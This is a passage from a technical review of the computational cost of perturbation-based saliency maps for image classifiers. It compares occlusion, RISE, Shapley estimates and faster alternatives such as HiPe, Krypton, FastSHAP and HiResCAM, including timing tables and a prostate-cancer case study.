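Later work on the same system provides some support. While looking for a faster replacement for occlusion, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, gave a pathologist maps from two methods that don't cover any tissue, without showing him the occlusion maps. He found the same patterns of evidence for cancer in both sets of maps, which makes it less likely that the black squares had produced them. But he had co-authored the original study and knew the patterns, so the same exercise with an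 outside pathologist would be stronger evidence.

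## Why are perturbation maps slow?

A perturbation map is slow to make because the network has to run again for every altered copy of the photograph. One run is quick. A GPU, the kind of processor that most networks run on, can classify a photograph with a medium-sized network in a few milliseconds. But a map takes hundreds or thousands of runs, and if the software does them one at a time, the total is about

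T = N × t,

where N is the number of altered photographs and t is the time for one forward pass. Making the masks and combining the scores also takes time, but usually much less.

Suppose that one run takes 5 milliseconds. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the totals are:

| Map | Forward passes | Time | Video frames that arrive meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-pixel patch, moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 | 2.2 seconds | 66 |
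| RISE with the published setting for ResNet50 | 8,000 | 40 seconds | 1,200 |
| One run for each pixel | 50,176 | 4 minutes 11 seconds | 7,526 |

The last column assumes 30 frames a second, which leaves time for six model runs per frame. One run is needed for the unaltered frame, so a method that maps every frame in real time could test only five regions.

Stefani and colleagues write that hiding every pixel separately can take several hours per image, which is realistic for larger photographs or slower processors. Hiding non-overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 pixels cuts the number of runs by a factor of 64, to 784, but the map then has only one value per block. A gradient-based map avoids this trade-off because it needs only one backward pass, however many pixels there are.

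### Running many images at once

A GPU can process several images together, and a single small image leaves much of it idle. Software therefore groups the altered photographs into batches, which changes the formula to

T = (N / B, rounded up) × t(B),

where B is the number of images in a batch and t(B) is the time for one batch. If a batch of 32 takes 40 milliseconds, the 441 runs need 14 batches and 0.56 seconds instead of 2.2. RISE needs 250 batches and 10 seconds.

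Larger batches stop helping once the processor is fully occupied. If 32 images already fill it, a batch of 64 takes 80 milliseconds, and the map still takes 0.56 seconds. Memory can run out earlier, since the GPU has to hold the intermediate results for every image in the batch. Kim, Cho and Chung measured this for gradient-based methods in *One-Step Pixel-Level Perturbation-Based Saliency Detector* (2021). Plain gradients produced 228 maps a second on ResNet-50 with batches of 64, and 80 a second on a vision transformer with batches of 32. Integrated gradients, which computes gradients for many intermediate versions of each image, was limited to batches of two on ResNet-50 and one on the transformer.

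Perturbation methods like occlusion and RISE need less memory per image than gradient methods, because without a backward pass the software can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Batching can make these methods several times faster, but it does not change the number of times the model has to run.

### What drives the number of runs up

The most direct cause of slowness is a finer step. Moving the 64-pixel patch by 4 pixels instead of 8 gives 41 positions in each direction, or 1,681 runs, which is nearly four times as many. Moving it by one pixel takes 25,921 runs.

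Larger photographs increase both factors in the formula, the number of runs and the time per run. If the side of the photograph doubles to 448 pixels while the patch and step stay the same, the 64-pixel patch has 2,401 positions instead of 441. The increase is close to four times when the patch is small compared with the photograph. Each run of a convolutional network also needs about four times as much arithmetic, because its filters scan four times as many pixels. At 20 milliseconds a run, the map takes 48 seconds, up from 2.2 for the smaller photograph. Doubling the patch and step as well keeps the number of runs at 441, so only the time per run increases. A run of a standard vision transformer can take more than four times as long, because the network compares every pair of its input patches and the number of pairs grows 16 times.

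Measured times can grow more slowly than this. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) reports that occlusion on ResNet50 took 22 seconds for an image of 128 by 128 pixels and 93 seconds for one of 256 by 256, about four times as long rather than 16. This is probably because the smaller images left part of the GPU idle, so each run on a larger image took hardly any longer.

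Methods that draw masks at random have a further cost, because their values are estimates. In RISE, if the scores for the masks that leave a pixel visible have a standard deviation of s, the typical error of their average is

s / √(number of masks that leave the pixel visible).

With a standard deviation of 0.3 and half of the masks leaving the pixel visible, the error falls as follows:

| Masks | Typical error | Time at 5 milliseconds a run |
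|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.019 | 2.5 seconds |
| 2,000 | 0.009 | 10 seconds |
| 8,000 | 0.005 | 40 seconds |
| 32,000 | 0.002 | 160 seconds |

With random masks, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. The same is true of Shapley values estimated from random orders. Someone who needs only the brightest region can stop early, but telling apart two regions whose values differ by 0.01 takes thousands of masks. The sliding patch gives the same map every time, so it has no sampling error.

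Exact Shapley values take far longer to compute, because each additional region doubles the number of combinations to run. With 16 regions, the 65,536 runs take five and a half minutes at 5 milliseconds each. With 49 regions, the runs would take about 89,000 years.

In practice, software limits the number of samples, which can hide the exponential growth. Zhou and colleagues measured SHAP's running time on images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels, a 64-fold increase in the number of pixels. The time rose only from 1.6 to 4.2 seconds, although they describe it as growing exponentially with the number of pixels. Even the smallest of these images has 1,024 pixels, far too many for an exact calculation, so the program must have been estimating the values.

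### What researchers have measured

Nishankar and colleagues also timed the methods in their comparison on a single GPU. Most gradient and activation-map methods took between 21 and 40 milliseconds. Integrated gradients took 0.48 seconds, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and occlusion 11.0. Small differences among the fast methods mean little. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and the plain gradient took 32, even though the plain gradient needs fewer passes, so something other than the number of passes must explain the difference.

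Other studies rank the slow methods differently. Klotz and colleagues measured 2.0 seconds for occlusion and 28.6 for LIME on aerial images, so LIME was 14 times slower than occlusion instead of seven times faster. Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *SSplain*, explained a classifier of eye disease in premature infants and timed the methods on an ordinary processor without a GPU. The settings explain much of the disagreement:

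| Study | Network and processor | Occlusion settings | Occlusion | LIME | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | Average of eight networks, GPU | Not stated | 11.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.67 s |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet50, GPU | Not stated | 88.1 s | – | 5.8 s |
| Klotz and colleagues | ResNet-18, GPU | 50-pixel patch, step 10, 120-pixel image: 64 positions | 2.0 s | 28.6 s | – |
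| Sunger and colleagues | Inception, no GPU | 16-pixel patch, step 4, 224-pixel image: 2,809 positions | 114.6 s | 27.9 s | – |

Occlusion was fast for Klotz and colleagues because their large patch had only 64 positions. Sunger and colleagues used 44 times as many positions, and each run took about 41 milliseconds. LIME finished first in their test because they gave it only 200 altered images, even though each image took 139 milliseconds, more than three times as long as an occlusion run. Part of that time probably went into building the images and fitting the linear model, which the simple formula doesn't include.

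Some of the 2.0 seconds in the study by Klotz and colleagues may also have been avoidable. Each of their aerial images can belong to several of six classes, and they ran each method separately for each class. If the 2.0 seconds covers all six classes, the network ran 384 times, at about 5 milliseconds a run. Since every run gives the scores for all classes, 64 runs would have been enough for all six maps.

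The settings of the other two studies can only be estimated. At 5 to 10 milliseconds a run, the 11.0 seconds reported by Nishankar and colleagues correspond to 1,100 to 2,200 positions. They probably used far fewer than 8,000 masks for RISE, because processing that many in the reported 0.67 seconds would have required one GPU to handle about 12,000 images a second, in some cases with networks of up to 88 million parameters. At 5 milliseconds a run, the 88.1 seconds reported by Zhou and colleagues suggest roughly 18,000 positions, and so a step of only one or two pixels.

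Batching may explain another part of the differences. Three of the four studies used Captum for occlusion, and Captum runs one altered image at a time unless the user asks for more. Their times may therefore reflect this default setting more than the speed a GPU can reach.

Even the ratio between two methods' running times can differ from one study to another. Score-CAM, an activation-map method, turns each feature map into a mask and runs the network on the masked image, so it needs one forward pass per feature map. It was 144 times slower than Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs in *Fusion-CAM* (2026) (4.04 seconds against 0.028), but only 8.2 times slower in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which used a different network and brain scans.

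A published time for "occlusion" is of little use without the patch size, step, image size and batch size. *A Benchmark Study* (2026) gives the first two, a 10-pixel patch and a step of 10, so a 224-pixel image needs about 500 runs. Readers can multiply that number by the time one run takes on their own computer, which gives a better forecast than any figure in the table.

### Does the extra time buy a better map?

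Nishankar and colleagues conclude that "cost buys no fidelity" from a chart of running time against results in the pointing game, a test of localisation. On that measure they are right. Occlusion took about 400 times as long as Grad-CAM, but averaged over the eight networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.88, LIME 0.87, occlusion 0.84 and RISE 0.78. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result with another measure of localisation. Occlusion took 70 times as long as integrated gradients but placed slightly less of its importance on the object (47% against 50%).

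But this pointing game measures localisation, not faithfulness, and a random point already scores 0.61. The study's two faithfulness measures showed no significant differences between the methods, so they neither support nor refute the slogan.

Results on aerial images are mixed. Averaged over three collections, occlusion had the best score on one faithfulness measure, 0.73 against 0.71 for Grad-CAM, but scored lower than Grad-CAM on the other, 0.58 against 0.61. On the collection for which Klotz and colleagues published times, occlusion scored higher than Grad-CAM on both measures but took 17 times as long. Both measures involve hiding parts of the image, which favours occlusion. LIME was by far the slowest method and scored lower than occlusion on both measures, so a slower method is not necessarily more faithful.

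On the prostate network described earlier, Krebs and colleagues removed the regions that each map marked and found that activation maps, which need a single pass, did significantly better than occlusion. But on retinal images, Sunger and colleagues found that the slowest of nine existing methods was also the best on most of their tests. That method, extremal perturbation, optimises a mask with a fixed area and took 222 seconds. Their own method, which optimises a mask in 50 steps instead of 400, did better and took 30 seconds.

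These results all compare different methods. Within a single method, more perturbations make the results more reliable but take proportionally longer, according to Klotz and colleagues. The extra runs make the map a better estimate of what the method measures, but they can't fix a bad choice of replacement or a patch that misses repeated evidence. For example, a RISE map made with a million black masks would be a very precise estimate of how the network responds to black masks, even if black were a bad replacement.

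### How long can the user wait?

Whether a map is too slow depends on what someone wants to do with it. At 5 milliseconds a run, without batching, three typical deadlines allow the following:

| Use | Time for one map | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Live video at 30 frames a second | 33 milliseconds | 6 |
| Interactive session in which a user waits for each map | 5 seconds | 1,000 |
| Review of 1,000 photographs in 12 hours | 43 seconds | 8,640 |

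Even the fast methods leave little time to spare on live video. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds in the measurements by Nishankar and colleagues, which at 30 frames a second leaves about 6 for everything else the system does with each frame. But nobody can study 30 maps a second, so a map usually only has to be ready when someone needs it to make a decision. Suppose a camera checks parts on a conveyor belt that moves one metre a second, and an operator has to decide whether to stop it. If the map takes 2.2 seconds, the part has travelled 2.2 metres by the time the operator sees why the classifier rejected it. That may be acceptable if the packing machine is ten metres away, but not if it is one metre away.

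In an interactive session, a wait of a few seconds is bearable. A map with 441 patch positions can be made in that time, as can the RISE and LIME maps that Nishankar and colleagues timed, but their occlusion maps take longer. Following the advice to compare several patch sizes or replacements lengthens the wait, because each one needs its own set of runs.

People reviewing a network's decisions afterwards can wait longest for a single map, but they may need a very large number of maps. Making one occlusion map for each of 1,000 photographs on eight networks, at 11.0 seconds each, takes more than 24 hours. To measure stability, Nishankar and colleagues made three slightly changed copies of each photograph, and every copy needs a new map, which adds another three days for occlusion alone. The computing time therefore limits how thoroughly researchers can test perturbation methods, as well as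 who can use them.

### Why more processors don't solve the problem

Latency is the time from receiving an image to having its map, and throughput is the number of maps a system makes per hour. Adding GPUs easily raises throughput because each GPU can work on a different image. Ten GPUs finish an overnight review in about a tenth of the time one GPU would take, but each map still takes just as long to make.

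With live video, it is easy to mistake a high output rate for real-time performance. If each map takes 2.2 seconds, 67 GPUs taking turns can produce 30 maps a second, one for every frame, but every map still arrives 2.2 seconds late.

Batches have the same effect on a smaller scale. Kim and colleagues reported 228 gradient maps a second for ResNet-50, an average of 4.4 milliseconds a map. But they computed the maps in batches of 64, so each map was ready only when its batch finished, after about 0.28 seconds. On live video, the first image's map would be delayed further while the other 63 images arrived.

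To cut latency, several GPUs have to share the work on one map. The sliding patch and RISE allow this because no run depends on the result of another. If a batch of 32 takes 40 milliseconds, 14 GPUs could process the 441 altered photographs in that time, one batch each. Distributing the photograph and collecting the scores would take additional time, and 40 milliseconds is already too slow for 30 frames a second. Smaller batches on more GPUs would be faster, but each GPU would be partly idle, and all of them would be serving a single camera. However many GPUs share the photographs, the map takes at least as long as one forward pass, because each layer of the network needs the output of the one before it.

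Optimised masks are harder to speed up this way. Each step adjusts the mask from the previous step, so the steps can't run at the same time. If a forward and a backward pass together take 15 milliseconds, the 300 steps that Fong and Vedaldi used take 4.5 seconds, and a second GPU would hardly shorten that.

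## How can the maps be made faster, and at what price?

Adding processors doesn't reduce the number of forward passes a map needs or the work in each pass. A developer can reduce the computation per map by hiding fewer regions, reusing work between runs, training a second network to predict the map, or switching to a method that needs only one pass. Hiding fewer regions and reusing work can still measure how the classifier responds when a region disappears. The other two methods estimate that response instead, which is much faster, but the map can be wrong about the classifier.

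### Skipping regions that don't matter

A sliding patch spends as many runs on empty sky as on the dog. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, start with large patches and use smaller ones only where the score fell. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, their method, hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into 8 by 8 cells and cover blocks of two by two cells, moving one cell at a time. The blocks are 56 pixels wide and have 49 positions.
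2. Fill each block with its own average colour and run the network. If the score falls, add the fall to every pixel in the block.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values on the map so far.
4. Halve the width of the cells and repeat step 2, but only for blocks that contain a pixel at or above the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the blocks reach their smallest size or none passes the threshold.

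The patches shrink from 56 pixels to 28 and then 14. Full scans at all three sizes would take 49 + 225 + 961 = 1,235 runs. If only 25 patches pass the threshold at each of the two smaller sizes, the map takes 49 + 25 + 25 = 99 runs.

Cooper and colleagues compared HiPe with other methods on ResNet50, using photographs of everyday scenes:

| Method | Seconds per map | Pointing game | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
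|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Fixed-area mask | 53.4 | 55.7% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 57.3% | 0.67 | 0.41 |

HiPe was 27 times faster than RISE and scored only slightly worse on these tests. Grad-CAM was about 30 times faster than HiPe and did about as well, so the main reason to choose HiPe over Grad-CAM is that it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

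The savings depend on the first pass finding the right places. If the map's values range from 0 to 0.70 after that pass, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.35. A dog's tail with a value of 0.30 remains on the map as a coarse block, and HiPe doesn't test it with smaller patches. Cooper and colleagues chose the midpoint because a single strong region raises it sharply, which saves many runs but leaves weaker evidence unrefined. A large patch can also cover one feature that supports the class and another that counts against it. If the two effects cancel, HiPe may discard both.

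HiPe covers only one place at a time, so it has the same problem as the sliding patch on the photograph of two dogs. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect features that matter more in combination than separately. If no patch lowers the score, every value on the map is zero and so is the threshold, so every block passes and HiPe makes all 1,235 runs to produce a blank map. In practice, some patch will usually lower the score slightly, and HiPe will refine that area even if the drop is meaningless.

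Adaptive sampling applies the same idea to masks that hide many regions at once. TRACE, the search described earlier, draws random sets of regions and then favours the regions that appeared in the best sets. Ranking 64 regions by adding the best one at each step takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs. The number of runs TRACE takes is the number of rounds times the number of masks per round, however many regions there are, so 20 rounds of 50 masks take 1,000 runs. The masks within a round can share a batch, but the rounds must run in sequence because each depends on the results of the previous one. An unlucky first round could also steer the search towards the wrong part of the photograph. To reduce this risk, Gu and colleagues mix a little uniform sampling into every update, so that all regions keep some chance of selection.

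Their second method, CoPAIR, merges the regions into coarse groups, tests each group alone, and then tests pairs of the highest-scoring groups. It can find some combinations that HiPe misses. But it never pairs a group that scores poorly alone, even if that group would be decisive together with another. Gu and colleagues also note that a coarse group can merge part of an object with background.

Grouping also makes Shapley values faster to compute. The Owen value, a variant for grouped players, divides the score among the regions of one group while every other group is either fully visible or fully hidden. With 16 regions in four groups of four, this requires 464 combinations instead of 65,536. At 5 milliseconds a run, that takes 2.3 seconds instead of five and a half minutes. The result depends on how the groups are drawn. Zhou and colleagues object that uniform grids and ordinary superpixels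 can split an object or join unrelated areas, which makes the values unstable or misleading.

### Reusing the work of the first run

For each patch position, occlusion runs the network on the whole altered photograph, even though a patch 16 pixels wide changes only half a percent of it. Krypton, the tool Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019) present in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, stores every layer's output for the original photograph and recomputes only the values that each patch can affect. In its exact mode, it produces the same map as ordinary occlusion.

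The saving shrinks in deeper layers because each filter combines neighbouring values and so spreads the change. If the changed area is w cells wide before a layer, its width afterwards is

(w + k − 1) / s, rounded up,

where k is the width of the filter and s is its step. VGG16 has five blocks of layers with filters three cells wide, so each of these layers adds two cells to the width. Between blocks, a pooling layer halves the grid. For a 16-pixel patch in the middle of the photograph, the formula gives:

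| Block | Width of the grid | Width of the changed area at the end of the block | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

By the end of the fifth block, Krypton has nothing left to reuse. It computes the final layers in full because they connect every value in one layer to every value in the next.

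Nakandala and colleagues measured the exact version against ordinary occlusion in batches, with a 16-pixel patch and a step of 4:

| Network | Speed-up without a GPU | Speed-up with a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 times | 3.9 times |
| ResNet18 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Inception3 | 1.5 times | 0.7 times |

Krypton made Inception3 slower on a GPU, because the network's many parallel branches make it hard to keep the GPU busy with small updates. An early version of Krypton gave no speed-up on a GPU for any of the three networks, because it copied the stored pieces one at a time. Nakandala and colleagues had to write their own GPU code to copy them in parallel.

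Krypton can go faster if the user accepts an approximate map. One shortcut stops the changed area from growing beyond a set share of the grid and ignores the effects at its edges. Another scans the photograph with a large step S_1 and returns with a small step S_2 only to the fraction r where the score fell most. The second shortcut reduces the number of runs by a factor of

S_1² / (S_2² + r × S_1²).

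With steps of 16 and 4 and r = 0.25, the factor is 3.2. On eye scans, where the diseased area is usually small, Nakandala and colleagues set r to 0.1, and the full set of shortcuts made VGG16 maps 34.5 times faster without a GPU and 16 times faster with one. On chest X-rays, where the affected area can be large, they set r to 0.4, and the speedups fell to 13.8 and 8.6 times, respectively. They warn that the coarse scan may overlook regions smaller than the patch. They judged the approximate maps by how similar they looked to the exact ones. This is a reasonable test of the shortcut, but it does not measure faithfulness.

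Krypton's method saves little computation on a vision transformer, because the first attention layer mixes information across all patches, so covering one patch can change every value computed afterward. It also saves little when used with RISE on any network, because masks that hide half of the photograph leave few stored values that can be reused.

*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* replaces the runs with arithmetic. This 2022 paper estimates the score after covering a patch as

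f(x with patch) ≈ f(x) + sum over all pixels of (gradient × change in the pixel).

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch, but the resulting map has the weaknesses of a gradient map, even though it looks like an occlusion map. The formula assumes that covering a patch is a small change, which is doubtful when a grey square hides a dog's eye. It also treats the effect of a large patch as the sum of its pixels' separate effects, so it would miss the larger effect for the dog whose eyes mattered little separately but a great deal together.

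### Training a second network to draw the map

Optimising a mask takes hundreds of steps for each photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a masking network once, in advance, to produce masks that score well on the objective described earlier. The network then takes a photograph and a class and returns a mask in one forward pass.

The masking network begins with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, whose weights stay fixed. For a 224-pixel photograph, its last scanning layer describes the image on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A filter then weakens the cells that don't fit the requested class:

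Y = X × σ(X · C),

where X is the list of numbers that describes a cell, C is a list that the network learns for the class, and σ turns their product into a value between 0 and 1. Further layers enlarge the grid step by step and add detail from the earlier layers of the ResNet. The result is a mask of 56 by 56 cells, which the software stretches to the size of the photograph.

Dabkowski and Gal trained the masking network on 250,000 ImageNet photographs. When they always requested the correct class, the network learned to mark the dominant object regardless of the request. They therefore requested a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalised only the size of the mask. The network could minimise this penalty only by returning an empty mask, so it had to use the requested class.

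The trained network processes more than 100 photographs a second on a standard GPU. It was also tested on localisation, which is not a measure of faithfulness. With the GoogLeNet classifier, a box drawn around the network's mask failed to match the object in 36.9% of photographs, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks and 46.3% for a box always placed in the centre.

Each classifier needs its own masking network. Dabkowski and Gal trained separate ones for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a developer who retrains a classifier should also retrain its masking network. Training a masking network requires gradients from the classifier, but the finished network works without access to the classifier.

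The larger drawback is that a masking network explains a photograph without running the classifier on altered versions of it. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the network may have its own biases. Gu and Tresp point out that training minimises the error over a whole dataset, so the explanation for one image can still be wrong, which they consider unacceptable in fields such as medicine. The risk is probably greatest for unusual photographs, which are often the ones that need explaining. An example is a photograph of a polar bear on grass, when every polar bear in the training photographs stood on snow.

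Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to predict Shapley values. Calculating correct values for thousands of training photographs would take far too long, so they use a rule that doesn't need them. At each training step, the software hides a random set of regions and compares the class score with the explainer's prediction:

error = [v(S) − v(nothing visible) − sum of the predicted values in S]²,

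where S is the set of visible regions and v is the score. If the values must add up to the total change in score, then the values with the smallest average error are the Shapley values.

The photograph of two dogs shows why. The total change is 0.80, and either dog alone also raises the score by 0.80. If the explainer predicts 0.30 and 0.50, the squared errors for the two masks that show a single dog are 0.25 and 0.09, a total of 0.34. With the correct values, 0.40 each, the total is 0.32, the smallest possible for any division of the 0.80. In their image experiments, Jethani and colleagues didn't force the values to add up to the total change, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those maps.

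They measured these times for photographs from ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Average time per map | Accuracy with important regions removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with important regions restored (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 2.4 milliseconds | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 18 milliseconds | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 seconds | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP with a network adapted to gaps | 35 seconds | 0.61 | 0.82 |

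The accuracies are averages over different shares of the image. Training FastSHAP took 146 minutes, about as long as making 135 maps with ordinary KernelSHAP. Sampling still did better on one of the two tests when it used a network adapted to hidden regions. A user who doubts a sampled map can also improve it by adding more runs, while a trained explainer always gives the same map for a given image.

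FastSHAP uses such an adapted network, called a surrogate, in place of the classifier on partly hidden images, so it needs only the classifier's outputs, even during training. But the map then depends on two networks besides the classifier, and either could introduce errors.

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) developed ViT Shapley, a version for vision transformers. They hide patches by blocking attention to them, and train the classifier further to handle the missing patches. The explainer then predicts values for all 196 patches in one pass. In their tests, these values were as accurate as KernelSHAP's after about 120,000 runs of the classifier, which would take ten minutes at 5 milliseconds each. They also prove that the average error approaches zero as training approaches its optimum, but this doesn't guarantee a small error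 on any particular photograph.

On photographs, ViT Shapley had a deletion score of 0.69, compared with 0.86 for RISE and 0.95 for a random order. This test favours ViT Shapley because it used the same adapted classifier that had supplied the method's training targets. ViT Shapley still led on a related test with a separately trained network. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on the altered images, as ROAR does, several other methods did better than ViT Shapley. They think the shapes of the removed areas revealed the class.

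More recent work tries to avoid training an explainer for every classifier. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, train two copies of a transformer on ImageNet, one to classify and the other to classify and explain. They subtract the first copy's weights from the second's and add 0.7 times the difference to another classifier:

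new weights = target's weights + 0.7 × (weights with explanations − weights without).

This works only if all the networks started from the same pre-trained model. On ten other datasets, the edited classifiers produced a map in the same pass as their answer, and average accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.6%. Their ten most important patches had an average overlap of 0.28 with those from a 500-run KernelSHAP map. A second, independent 500-run KernelSHAP map had an overlap of only 0.21 with the first, so the reference was noisy.

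The edited network owes part of this success to learning where important patches usually are, whatever the image. Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated the training with maps shuffled between photographs, so that each photograph had another's map. This still gave 96% of the improvement in ranking all the patches, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important one. The map also explains the edited classifier rather than the original, and Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend methods such as KernelSHAP when the classifier in use must not change.

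Trained explainers are now being used beyond image classifiers. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses FastSHAP for models that answer questions about pictures, because sampling can take thousands of model runs to explain one answer.

### Replacing occlusion in a prostate cancer system

A developer can also give up perturbation and use a gradient or activation map. Krebs and colleagues tested this on the prostate cancer network for which Gallo and colleagues had used occlusion. They timed occlusion and four faster methods on one slide, divided into 1,499 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels:

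| Method | Time per tile | Time per slide | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.04 s | 1.0 min | 1.1 GB |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.2 min | 1.6 GB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.2 min | 1.6 GB |
| Composite-LRP | 0.11 s | 3.0 min | 2.5 GB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.9 min | 36.3 GB |

CAM weights each feature map by its connection to the class in the network's last layer. HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM, but multiplies each cell of a feature map by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient. Composite-LRP passes the class score backwards through the layers to the pixels.

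With the original study's patch settings, occlusion needs more than 350 runs per tile, yet HiResCAM was only 13 times faster. Batching probably explains most of the difference, and also why occlusion used so much memory. After Krebs and colleagues added their own version of HiResCAM to their software, the time for all 87 slides fell from 3.3 days to 2 hours. This 40-fold speedup is larger than the earlier 13-fold one, so part of it probably came from the new software rather than the method.

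The faster maps did not seem less faithful. All three activation-map methods beat occlusion on ROAD, but Composite-LRP did worse. HiResCAM did worse than the other two activation-map methods when the test removed larger shares of the image. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best localisation, measured as the share of the map inside the pathologists' tumour outlines.

Krebs and colleagues measured usefulness by how closely each map agreed with the occlusion map, because the earlier study had found occlusion maps meaningful to pathologists. HiResCAM agreed most closely. A method that copies occlusion's mistakes also scores well on this measure, however, and their own ROAD results suggest that occlusion was the less faithful method. High agreement shows that HiResCAM can replace occlusion without changing what pathologists see, but it is poor evidence that either map is right.

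The pathologist reviewed two sets of maps, one from CAM and one from HiResCAM. Both showed the known evidence for cancer, but only CAM also showed the patterns that count against it, which had helped explain a missed tumour in the earlier study. He also reported that HiResCAM was more sensitive to two of the cancer patterns, which led to "much more false positive labels". Krebs and colleagues still judged HiResCAM the best method overall. CAM took half the time, and may be the better choice for a developer investigating missed tumours.

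The study covers one network, one kind of tissue and one pathologist. The network is a VGG-16, a convolutional design that suits activation maps, and Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT shows that the result may not carry over to another design. Before giving up occlusion, a developer can repeat the comparison on a sample of their own images, which takes far less time than making occlusion maps for all of them.

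### Speed, access and direct measurement

The methods differ in how much access to the classifier they need, and in whether the values on the map come from running it on altered images:

| Method | Reported speed | Access needed | Values from altered images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 s per map | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| TRACE | Set by the chosen number of runs | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
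| Krypton, exact version | 0.7 to 5.4 times as fast as occlusion | Every layer | Yes |
| Masking network | Over 100 maps a second | Gradients during training, then none | No |
| FastSHAP | 2.4 ms per map on average | Outputs during training, then none | No |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s per tile | Layers and gradients | No |

Video at 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds per image, and only the two trained explainers take well under that. Their published times are averages over many images, so a developer would have to check that a single image is equally fast. HiResCAM was too slow for live video on the large tissue tiles, though it might be fast enough on smaller images. No method that runs the classifier on altered images has a reported time close to the limit.

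A live system can still use the time left before the next image arrives to test a fast map. If the classifier takes 5 milliseconds a run and the explainer takes 2.4, there is time for five more classifier runs. One can cover the region that the explainer marked, and another an equal area of background for comparison. These runs can expose a wrongly marked region, but they are too few to search for one that the explainer missed.
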